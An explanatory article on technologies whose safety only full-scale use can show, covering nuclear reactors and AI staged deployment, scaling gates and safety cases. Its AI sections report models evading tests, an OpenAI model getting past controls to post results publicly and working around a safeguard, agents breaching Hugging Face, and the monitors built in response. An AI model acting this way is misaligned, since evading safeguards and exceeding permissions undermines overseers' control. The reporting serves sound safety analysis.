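# Halting or reversing a technology when only full-scale use can show whether it is safe

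## Why some technologies can be tested only by using them

The one-way-bridge dilemma occurs when only full-scale use can show whether a technology is safe, and nobody can undo full-scale use. The name refers to an imaginary bridge that engineers can test only by crossing it, and can cross in only one direction. Real technologies fit this image to different degrees, and much of the disagreement about them is over how well they fit. Nuclear engineers were already arguing about the problem in the 1960s and 1970s. Similar questions arise for climate engineering, gene technology and driverless cars, and above all for artificial intelligence (AI).

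Most products can be tested adequately before anyone depends on them. A ladder maker can load a sample until it breaks, strengthen the design and test again. This works because a broken ladder costs little and a ladder behaves in the workshop much as it will in a house.

### The three premises

The dilemma arises when partial tests cannot show whether a technology is safe, full-scale use would show it, and full-scale use is irreversible. A partial test is any test of a component, a smaller version, a simulation or a limited release. A full-scale test means observing the complete system in the real conditions of its use. When all three conditions hold, people can find out whether the technology is safe only after they have committed to using it, when the answer can no longer affect their decision.

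One serious failure in full-scale use shows at once that a system is dangerous, but a run without failures shows much less. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), a three-year project led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated how likely American power reactors were to have a severe accident. Rasmussen's team wrote that the risks "had to be estimated, rather than measured". They put the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and liquefies, at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Plants of the type they studied had by then run for only about 200 reactor-years without one.

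That record gave almost no information about the true melt rate. At the estimated rate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of 200 reactor-years without a melt is 99 per cent. At a rate twenty times higher, it is still 82 per cent. To rule out a rate above the estimate with 95 per cent confidence, operators would need about 60,000 reactor-years without a melt. That would take a hundred plants 600 years, and a society can come to depend on a technology long before use has shown that it is safe.

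### Weak and strong forms

A failure is recoverable if people can still stop, repair or withdraw the system afterwards, however much harm it caused. An air crash that kills everyone on board is a recoverable failure of that type of aircraft, because the remaining aircraft can still be repaired or withdrawn. In the weak form of the dilemma, failures at full scale are recoverable. People discover the danger by suffering it, perhaps after great harm, but they can still change course. In the strong form, the first serious failure is unrecoverable, so whatever people learn from it comes too late to use.

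Whether people can recover from a failure can change the decision to use a technology, even when the odds and the evidence stay the same. Suppose a technology is worth 1 unit if it is safe and has a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe. If a failure does 2 units of harm and people can then withdraw the system, the expected value of going ahead is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2, or 0.85. If the failure is unrecoverable and does 100 units of harm, the expected value is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100, or −4.05.

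The sum also leaves out the main benefit of trial and error, which is that the next version is usually safer than the last. In the strong form there is no next version. The past record is not much of a guide either, because if an unrecoverable failure would end the whole enterprise, any enterprise still running has never had one, however high the risk.

### Reactors and the limits of trial and error

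In the 1960s two American manufacturers were selling 1,000-megawatt reactors, far larger than any demonstration plant. *Proving the Principle*, the Idaho National Laboratory's history of the government's reactor testing station, reports that no safety test anywhere had covered a loss of coolant in a large reactor. If a pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, the chain reaction would stop, but radioactive decay would keep heating the fuel, enough to melt it. Applicants for licences proposed back-up cooling systems, which nobody had shown to work. In 1963 engineers began a $19.4 million programme to build a 50-megawatt reactor, fill it with instruments, run it and then withhold the coolant. The test was large but still partial, because the reactor was much smaller than those on sale.

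Wolf Häfele's *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges* (1973) explained why tests of this kind could narrow the gap but never close it. Häfele, a German reactor designer then at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, supported nuclear power and thought many of its opponents wrong, but he held that public concern about it was "not unfounded".

His argument starts from the difference between the laws of nature and the conditions under which they operate. Engineers understand the laws that govern a falling control rod. But to predict how a particular rod will fall in a particular reactor, they also need to know the exact state of the rod and everything around it, which no measurement fully captures. A residual risk therefore remains. By adding safety devices, designers can make the calculated chance of failure as low as they like, but never zero.

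Engineers traditionally dealt with this remaining uncertainty by building a machine, watching it fail and building a better one. Häfele thought this method unacceptable for reactor safety because the consequences would reach too far. "Every country is too small for that," he wrote, and eventually the globe would be too. Reactor engineers therefore test the pressure vessel, the control rods and the pumps separately and infer how the whole plant will behave. The inference depends on a prior idea of how the parts will interact, and joining them creates conditions that no component test included. So engineers want to test the largest units they can, but the larger the unit, the more the result depends on the circumstances of that one test. A test of a whole plant shows only that this plant worked at that time and place.

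Häfele gave low-dose radiation as a case in which even full-scale use would not show whether a technology is safe, so people must decide without knowing. Two critics of nuclear power, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, had taken the cancer rate observed at doses of about 50 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and scaled it down in a straight line. They calculated that the permitted public dose of 0.17 rem a year would cause thousands of extra cancers in the United States. At the 0.005 rem that plants kept to in practice, their method gives about 120. That dose is ten thousand times lower than the doses at which the rate was observed, and no experiment could check the extrapolation. Full-scale use could not check it either, because the country had 300,000 cancer cases a year. Chance alone would change that total by several hundred, which would hide an extra 120.

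Häfele saw formal argument as a substitute for trial and error. In American licensing proceedings, designers had to defend a specific plant against its opponents, before a responsible body and to a deadline, and over several rounds the two sides usually moved closer together. An important weakness of this substitute is that a hearing can examine only the dangers that somebody present has thought of, and it produces no new observations of the plant.

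### Knowledge that comes too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in England, described a broader difficulty. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot tell what its effects will be. Once the effects are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

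The Collingridge dilemma can arise without any risk of catastrophe, and would apply to a road network or a payment system. It belongs with the weak form because it describes correction becoming harder, not impossible. Collingridge's remedy also fits that form. He recommended flexible technologies that people can introduce in small steps and whose failures have minor consequences, and he advised against designs that rule out trial and error. This advice is sound for a society that can still choose such a design, but it does not help one that wants the benefits of a technology for which none exists.

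The sociologists Krohn and Weyer (1994) argue in *Society as a laboratory* that societies let researchers make mistakes freely, provided the mistakes stay inside the laboratory. Researchers must be able to reverse or interrupt an experiment, or its effects must be negligibly small. New technologies increasingly break this condition, because engineers can learn how a complex system interacts with its surroundings only by installing it there, so society itself becomes the laboratory. Safety researchers then need observable events to test their theories, but the relevant events are the accidents the theories are meant to prevent.

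Krohn and Weyer argue that an accident can be an experiment even though nobody plans it. They say an experiment requires hypotheses about future events, a situation in which to observe the outcome, and an organised research process around it. Risk modellers and investigators supply these even when the operator has purely commercial aims. The argument works well for reactors, where detailed predictions came before the accidents. It is less convincing where researchers framed the hypothesis only afterwards, and Krohn and Weyer concede that some of their cases could be recognised as experiments only after something had gone wrong.

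One of those cases is Aegis, an American naval defence system designed with Soviet weapons in mind. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, fighting in the confined waters of the Persian Gulf, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The official inquiry blamed human error, but Krohn and Weyer argue that the designers lacked reliable data on how crews and equipment behave together in battle, and that only battle can provide such data.

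Companies can also fail to act on knowledge gained through use. The chemical company Boehringer traced a skin disease among its workers to dioxin, a by-product of herbicide manufacture, and in 1957 it warned other manufacturers and sent them a cleaner process. Someone at the American firm Dow filed the letter and forgot it. As demand grew, manufacturers expanded production by the old method.

The nuclear winter hypothesis is an example of the strong form. John Birks and Paul Crutzen proposed in 1982 that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war would block the sun, and the theory predicts that temperatures would fall by roughly 20°C. Only a nuclear war would test it fully. In 1987 a thunderstorm set fire to 203 square kilometres of forest on the border of California and Oregon, and meteorologists measured a local cooling of about the predicted size. According to Krohn and Weyer, researchers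 took this as support for the basic assumptions and not as proof. The burnt area was about a thousandth of what might burn in a world war, and nobody would burn an area that large as an experiment.

### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama put the predictions of reactor safety research to an unplanned test. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975), sent to other plants twelve days later, describes how it started. Workers had opened a seal in the wall between the room where control cables spread out and the Unit 1 reactor building to add cables. They closed the hole with temporary material and held a candle to it to check for air leaks. The material was highly combustible and caught fire. By design, the air pressure was slightly higher on the workers' side, so the draught carried the flames through the wall. The workers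 fought the fire they could see, which spread only a few feet, and did not realise that the fire was also destroying cables on the other side.

The fire burned for nearly seven hours and disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of Unit 1 and most of those of Unit 2, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #98*. The operators shut both reactors down and kept the cores covered with pumps meant for other purposes. About five and a half hours in, the controls for Unit 1's pressure relief valves failed, and repairs took about four hours. If all of those valves had been unusable, the single pump feeding the reactor at high pressure could not have supplied enough water, and the crew would have had about two hours to bring in another source.

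Safety experts had considered large electrical fires before the one at Browns Ferry, although Krohn and Weyer come close to saying that they had never thought of such a fire. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), an appendix to the *Reactor Safety Study*, the draft of August 1974 "did not specifically address" these fires, but Rasmussen's team had considered them qualitatively. They judged a fire near the cable room improbable, expected fire-fighting to contain it, and relied on the separation of cables to prevent a large release of radioactivity. The first fire rules, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) dates to February 1971, called for noncombustible materials "wherever practical". But nobody had considered the combination of an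 open wall, a flammable temporary seal, a pressure difference and a candle in a running plant. Häfele said no analysis could list all such particular conditions, and two rounds of licensing review, in 1966 and in 1970–72, had not identified these.

After the fire, Rasmussen's team estimated that its potential to cause a core melt was about 20 per cent of the risk from all other causes combined. Since they had allowed for an error of up to a factor of five in their probabilities, they concluded that their overall result stood, though they added that the figure might have limited applicability because it described only the fire that had occurred. The conclusion is fair within those limits, but the uncertainty was so wide that a route to disaster the team had left out could add a fifth to the total risk without changing the result. The published study says there is "no way of proving" that the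 team had considered every accident sequence.

The fire also qualifies what Häfele said about whole-plant tests. Even if a success shows only that one plant worked on one day, a failure can have lessons for many plants. Krohn and Weyer report that when the regulator had electrical safety systems tested again on the assumption that a candle flame might be dangerous, the tests revealed unexpected deficiencies in almost all American reactors. A review group at the regulator wrote in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976) that many things that now seemed evident "were not evident previously". New fire regulations followed in 1980. This is the weak form at its best, and it depended on operators who improvised successfully for several hours. Had the core melted, the harm would have been far greater, though other plants could still have applied the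 lesson.

### The evidence dilemma in AI

Governments face a related problem with general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research synthesis that 96 experts contributed to, calls it the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities sometimes advance quickly and unexpectedly, so policymakers have to act without a large body of evidence. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or "even make mitigation impossible", for instance after a sudden leap in capabilities.

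The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), keeps the term "evidence dilemma" but changes the emphasis. According to this edition, acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting can leave society vulnerable to serious harm. The first risk is close to Collingridge's worry about rigidity, except that the regulation becomes hard to change. The 2026 summary no longer mentions impossible mitigation, so the dilemma as worded there is compatible with the weak form, whereas the 2025 wording allows for the strong one. The evidence dilemma is also wider than the one-way bridge, since it concerns when to make policy and would exist even if developers could withdraw every system they released.

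Between the two editions, evidence has grown that partial tests do not settle whether a model is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that models have more often been able to tell a test from real use (evaluation awareness) and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Reactor components, by contrast, behave the same whether or not someone is inspecting them. In 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

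Releasing an AI model is reversible if the model runs only on the company's own computers, because the company can switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, cannot recall the copies. AI-assisted fraud is already widespread, but people can still respond to it, so it belongs to the weak form. A lasting loss of human control over AI systems would belong to the strong form. The *International AI Safety Report* says experts disagree about whether such risks are decades away or could cause society-wide harm within a few years.

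Companies and governments have begun to set rules in advance. The 2025 edition describes some that trigger protective measures when new evidence of risk appears, and others that require developers to show evidence of safety before release. The various proposals follow three main approaches, whose supporters disagree about the premises. Staged deployment widens access step by step, with monitoring and the power to stop at each step. Its supporters, including OpenAI, which calls its policy "iterative deployment", expect early failures to be recoverable. A scaling gate allows developers to train, use or release a larger or more capable system only after it passes stated tests, which assumes that partial tests can settle enough of the question. A halt stops development or deployment for a fixed time or until a condition is met. In the case of AI, its advocates argue that no test made before a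 system is able to overpower people can replace the first trial after it can.

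## The case for deploying in stages

Supporters of staged deployment accept that tests before release will miss some failures, so they argue that developers should meet those failures early, while the systems are weak and few people depend on them. In a 2023 statement OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote that it had to keep learning by "deploying less powerful versions of the technology" to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. Supporters want to replace one irreversible step with many small ones that people can correct.

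*How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) describes the change of mind behind this policy. OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people, to arrive at a single moment, when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In that case, developers could learn little about the decisive system from earlier ones, and could at best practise by treating weak systems with far more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this "continuous" view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so deployment helps safety.

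OpenAI expects deployment to improve its understanding of safety and misuse and to give society time to adapt. It also wants people to have the benefits of AI. In its 2023 statement, it said that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which makes it hard to plan without experience. It also said that deploying in stages lets people work out what rules they want "while the stakes are relatively low".

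In OpenAI's iterative deployment, the steps are successive models. Staged deployment also includes steps in which the developer widens access to a single model. A developer who does this assumes that the model will behave with many users roughly as it did with few. It is harder to be sure that a stronger model will fail in roughly the same ways as a weaker one, which the developer assumes when moving on to the next model.

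*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, recommends much the same strategy for most risks and calls it "observe and mitigate". Developers widen the use of a technology in stages, watch for harm through monitoring and incident reports, and add safeguards against the harms that occur. The paper argues that rules made in advance often backfire, and gives the example of the airline industry, where deregulation brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

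But they reject this strategy for harms large enough to damage humanity significantly, and want precautions in place before use. Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and had to rule it out by theoretical analysis. OpenAI makes a similar exception in its policy on severe risks, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which gives priority to capabilities whose harms would be "instantaneous or irremediable", among other criteria, and requires safeguards before the company deploys a model that has them. Both companies therefore offer learning from deployment as an answer to the weak form of the dilemma, in which failures are recoverable. Their critics mostly doubt that developers will know when they have crossed into the strong form.

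### How a staged deployment works

Developers first limit who may use the system and what it may do. A driverless-car company such as Waymo can start with a few streets in one city. For AI, OpenAI mentions using restricted environments, limiting access to trusted users, and releasing tools that an AI system has developed instead of the system itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research in sealed-off computing environments, internal deployment among the company's staff, and external deployment.

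The size of each stage determines which failures staff are likely to see. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, on average. If staff give it 1,000 tasks, the chance that they see the failure is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 10 per cent. With 30,000 tasks the chance is 95 per cent, and they should expect about three failures. A company that went straight to 10 million tasks should expect 1,000. A small stage prevents a great deal of harm, but if it is too small, staff may miss the failure and wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

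Someone also has to notice the failures, so the next step is monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step of its output. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

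Before a stage begins, developers decide what will make them stop, because a team that decides only after an alarm will usually have a deadline and a reason to carry on. Software engineers set these conditions in advance in a "canary" release, in which they expose a new version to a growing share of users. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, recommends pairing such releases with automatic criteria for continuing and triggers for rolling back, such as an alert that the system is leaking data or a change in how it uses its tools. OpenAI's rule of August 2026 sends staff an urgent alert when its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, which is a sensible default when they are in doubt.

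Rolling back means returning to an earlier version that worked. This can be harder than switching off a model, according to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on how engineers build and maintain such systems. A model may depend on particular data definitions and search indexes, so engineers have to record and restore the whole configuration. The paper cites an interview study whose title quotes a practitioner as saying "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production". The engineers interviewed use staged deployment and quick rollback to make up for what offline tests miss.

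Developers then turn the failure into a test that every later version must pass, and replay the original situation to see whether the repaired system or its new safeguards would handle it. OpenAI did this after agents running on its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026) reports that the company fed the recorded activity to its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sealed environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is a useful check on the repair, but engineers built the system knowing what had happened, so the result is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure. If the replay goes well, developers restore access and widen it, and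 the cycle starts again.

### The staged release of GPT-2

The best-known early example in AI is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The model could write several coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI held back the full version because it feared malicious use. The company first released the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), and released the largest, with 1.5 billion, nine months later. In the meantime, it published a set of the larger models' outputs and a basic method for detecting machine-written text, so that others could prepare.

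In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on its staged release of GPT-2, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained that the intervals between releases gave researchers time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. Critics, including many academic AI researchers, called the fears about the model overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

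OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, but it could not reverse any of them because people could download each model. It could withhold the next model, but even there its control was limited, since other developers were building similar systems. When OpenAI released the largest version in November, it noted that larger language models had appeared since August. It wrote that it had kept to its release plan so that the field would have "a test case of a full staged release process".

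*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of general-purpose models, suggested that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets early access. If the developer chooses, auditors may worry that they will lose access if they write an unflattering report.

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI cited GPT-2 as an example of outsized caution caused by expecting a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led the company's policy research, objected publicly after leaving. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Brundage praised most of the statement but called the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. Brundage said that none of this was based on a belief in a sudden leap.

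The record supports Brundage on how the release was conducted, since OpenAI now recommends the same sequence of small model, study and larger model. On motives, he is a participant defending his own work. His larger worry was that he thought the new account treated concerns as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, which he called "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". The history matters because people who count a precaution as a mistake whenever no harm follows will count every successful precaution as a mistake.

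OpenAI has also changed its wording. The version that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* describes the caution as "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. The current version calls it "outsized" and connects it with "safety lessons", which is slightly more favorable to the 2019 decision.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, is the fullest account by a developer of the whole cycle. The model it describes could work by itself on a hard problem for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that it had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

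OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model and monitored what it did. The model had been through the company's existing tests, which had not caught the behaviour that staff then saw. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way round. In one case, staff had told it to report a result only on an internal channel. It also found instructions to post results on a public site, spent an hour getting past the controls that should have prevented this, and posted the result there. In another case, it tried to get other systems' private answers to a problem it was supposed to solve. When a safeguard blocked the attempt, it worked around the safeguard and openly described doing so.

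The existing safeguards checked each action separately. Over a long run, a model can take a series of steps that each look acceptable but together produce something nobody would have approved. Tests designed for shorter tasks had therefore missed the problem, and tightening the old rules alone would not have been enough.

OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It found that the model remembered instructions less well over long runs and trained it to remember them better. It built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

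Staff then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Not all of the remaining incidents were trivial. The model explored some of its user's other machines without good reason, and tried but failed to reach machines belonging to other employees. In another session it ran a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since.

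The episode is good evidence that limited use can reveal failures that tests miss, and that a company can withdraw a valued system in response. It is weaker evidence that the repair worked. OpenAI is reporting on itself in support of its own policy, and it does not say how many incidents occurred or how many the new safeguards caught. It acknowledges that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour, because the model's choices are partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. The limits on access also did not contain everything. The model published a training method, and other researchers began using it before staff could withdraw it.

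In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), Mowshowitz praised the company for pausing and for its candour, but he thought it had treated the symptoms. He doubted that the model had just forgotten its instructions, because it knew about the restrictions when it pursued its goal. He argued that iteration works if developers use early failures to find the underlying problem, but that patching each new incident produces a more capable model that still tries to get round its limits. OpenAI reports that the model behaved more safely in use after the company improved it against the new tests. But the replay result measures how much misconduct the safeguards caught, and answering Mowshowitz would require measuring how often the model still attempts it.

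### What the method needs

Staged deployment works only if failures show early, which developers cannot guarantee. The safety policies of several AI companies rely on a model showing a milder ability before it acquires a dangerous one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that nobody can ensure that the milder ability will come first. A better way of drawing out what a model can do might improve both abilities at once.

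Someone also has to act on the early signs. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI staff had several warnings over weeks but did not stop the work, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company did better in September 2026, when a model in training reached the internet without permission. Business Today reports that monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

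For staging to work, the first failures must also be small. In the example above, a trial of 30,000 tasks had a 95 per cent chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks because the failure had a 95 per cent chance of happening. If that failure were a disaster, the trial would be as likely to cause it as to reveal it. Staging helps with such a failure only if a milder form comes first or monitors can catch the attempt before it succeeds. In its July account, OpenAI acknowledges that missed failures may have greater consequences as models take on longer and more complex tasks.

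Early failures must also resemble later ones, or their lessons will not apply. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release models very often with minor changes between them, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's models would differ so little. The long-running model is evidence for his view, because one change, its greater persistence, was enough to cause failures that the tests for earlier models did not cover.

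Finally, people must still be able to stop the technology. According to a Chinese news report, ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), OpenAI has built a control that can halt further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order. After the September incident, it stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. Such a control is useful only while the developer alone holds the model. In 2022 Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, first on its own servers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights, the trained parameters needed to run the model, leaked 12 days later, which ended the staging.

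Commercial pressure can make a technology harder to halt even when the technical means exist. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought OpenAI's pauses of August 2026 looked genuine. But he said that how long the effort lasted and how robust it was would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model behaves as intended.

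### Whether the path is gradual

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published a critique of OpenAI's statement in March 2025. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* gives its author's views, which are not necessarily shared by all of MIRI. It criticizes OpenAI for not explaining the gradual path its method depends on and for basing its plan on unproven assumptions.

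The critique starts with the word "continuous", which forecasters apply to progress when each new observation fits the trend they would have drawn from past data. Continuous progress can still be very fast, and OpenAI expects it to be. In its statement, the company predicts that the world after AGI will probably differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s, and that the transformation will begin within a few years. Predicting such an upheaval would not make it manageable. OpenAI also doesn't explain in the statement why it changed its mind about the path.

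MIRI's author also rejects the idea that developers can learn about safety only by building more powerful systems. Theory and past observation are evidence too, and nobody has a scientific duty to run an experiment that might kill everyone. The author thinks the company's most central assumption is that more capable AI will help solve the problem of keeping such systems under human control, which the company itself calls "not yet proven". An AI capable enough to solve that problem might already be capable of causing a catastrophe, and nobody knows how far apart those two levels are. The author concludes that the company should have to show that its plan is safe, rather than critics having to show that it is dangerous.

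The best reply to the complaint about the gradual path comes from a paper that DeepMind researchers published a month later. They assume that general abilities grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort, but not necessarily over calendar time. This avoids the confusion that MIRI's author complains of, because a company can increase computing power in small steps however quickly those steps follow one another. The researchers' argument also allows for sudden improvements that are moderate in size, rare and confined to narrow abilities.

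They offer four kinds of evidence:

- Large jumps are rare in fields where many people are working to improve one measure. Progress there comes from many separate problems, and solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks. A search through the history of technology did find several jumps worth more than a century of earlier progress, but few in relation to the number of cases searched.
- Scores on broad tests of AI are roughly predictable. In one study, forecasts for models trained with ten times more computing power were off by no more than 20 percentage points.
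- Scores on single tasks are less predictable, but gains of more than 50 points are unusual. The researchers found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90 per cent in one step, and the two they describe each followed a roughly tenfold increase in computing power.
- Particular theories of how a future jump might happen seem weak to them. They take most seriously the possibility of a threshold, such as a level of coherent reasoning that unlocks many abilities together.

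This evidence gives the gradual path the support that OpenAI's statement left out, but it covers less than staged deployment needs. An error of 20 points is large when judging whether a model can carry out a dangerous task. The smooth trends are also clearest between models of similar size, so they support small steps but give little reassurance about large ones. The researchers also point out that somebody outside the company might find a new way to draw abilities out of a model already in wide use, suddenly giving users abilities that no one had tested. Most importantly, the evidence is about what models can do, while the July failures arose from what a model was inclined to do when something stood in its way. A smooth trend in test scores would not have predicted those failures.

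Speed is a problem even if the steps are small. The DeepMind researchers expect AI to accelerate safety research along with other work, since the two involve many of the same tasks, but they say it is hard to predict whether this balance will last. *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* (Business Today, 2026) reports a similar concern from OpenAI, which warned in September 2026 that AI systems that improve themselves without sufficient safeguards could advance faster than people can understand or supervise. Developers might then take every step in order without having time to learn from one before the next. OpenAI's 2023 statement said that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, and that the company would then significantly change its plans. It did not specify how anyone would recognise that shift, a gap that the thresholds in the company's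 Preparedness Framework are partly meant to fill.

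## The case for testing before scaling up

Supporters of scaling gates want proof of safety before exposure, so developers would wait at each gate until somebody has shown that it is safe to go on. In a staged deployment, developers go on unless something has gone wrong.

The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. In August 2026 OpenAI tested its unreleased model Astra and announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest danger level for cyberattacks. This did not establish that Astra was dangerous, and a company deploying in stages might have proceeded with care. But OpenAI's own rules required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. The company also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

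Other industries test products before scaling up. Car makers crash-test a design before they sell it, and drug companies run clinical trials before doctors can prescribe a medicine. For AI, much of the debate is about how early in a model's life it should have to pass safety tests.

### The parts of a gate

A scaling gate needs a threshold, tests that show whether a model has reached it, safeguards for models that have, someone who decides, and a consequence for failing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has all of these.

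OpenAI's thresholds are levels of ability in three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the High level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the Critical level if it could open up new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

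OpenAI tests for these abilities with slower studies by experts and with automated evaluations, which it can repeat often. It needs the automated ones because it can now improve a model without a major new training run. A model with High capability must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model with Critical capability must also have them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Staff write one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards. A group of senior safety staff reads both and recommends approval, further testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

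Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice-president, said that if safeguards were not good enough, staff could not proceed with the affected work until they met the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* (2026). In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold.

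A gate of this kind can respond only to dangers that somebody knows how to test for. One of OpenAI's criteria for setting a threshold is that it considers the risk measurable. In 2025 it put several other risks, including working autonomously for long periods, deliberately underperforming on tests and undermining safeguards, into "research categories" for which it was still developing tests. The misconduct of OpenAI's long-running model in 2026 came closest to these categories, so the framework had no threshold for it. In August the company said that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

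Other developers have similar rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, dates the first such policy to September 2023. METR reports that at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to adopt these policies, and four more joined later. In 2025 it counted twelve companies that had published one.

### Safety cases

A capability test shows what a model can do, but not whether the model, together with its safeguards, is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power make that kind of judgement by writing safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

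A safety case divides a claim about one system in one setting into narrower claims and supports each with evidence. Suppose a company wants its staff to use a new model, and claims that the risk of the model copying itself to outside computers is acceptable. It might argue that the model failed to get out of its closed environment when testers told it to try, that monitors would notice an attempt within minutes, and that staff could stop the model before the attempt succeeded. Reviewers can then challenge each of these claims. If the monitors work by reading the model's written reasoning, and the model often leaves its plans out of that reasoning, the claim about monitors fails, and so does the main claim. To give the same model to the public, the company would need a new case, because the setting would be different.

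*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends such arguments for decisions about development, including training, as well as deployment. In September 2026 OpenAI adopted a similar position in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability adds complexity that makes them hard to write as rigorously as those for aircraft or reactors.

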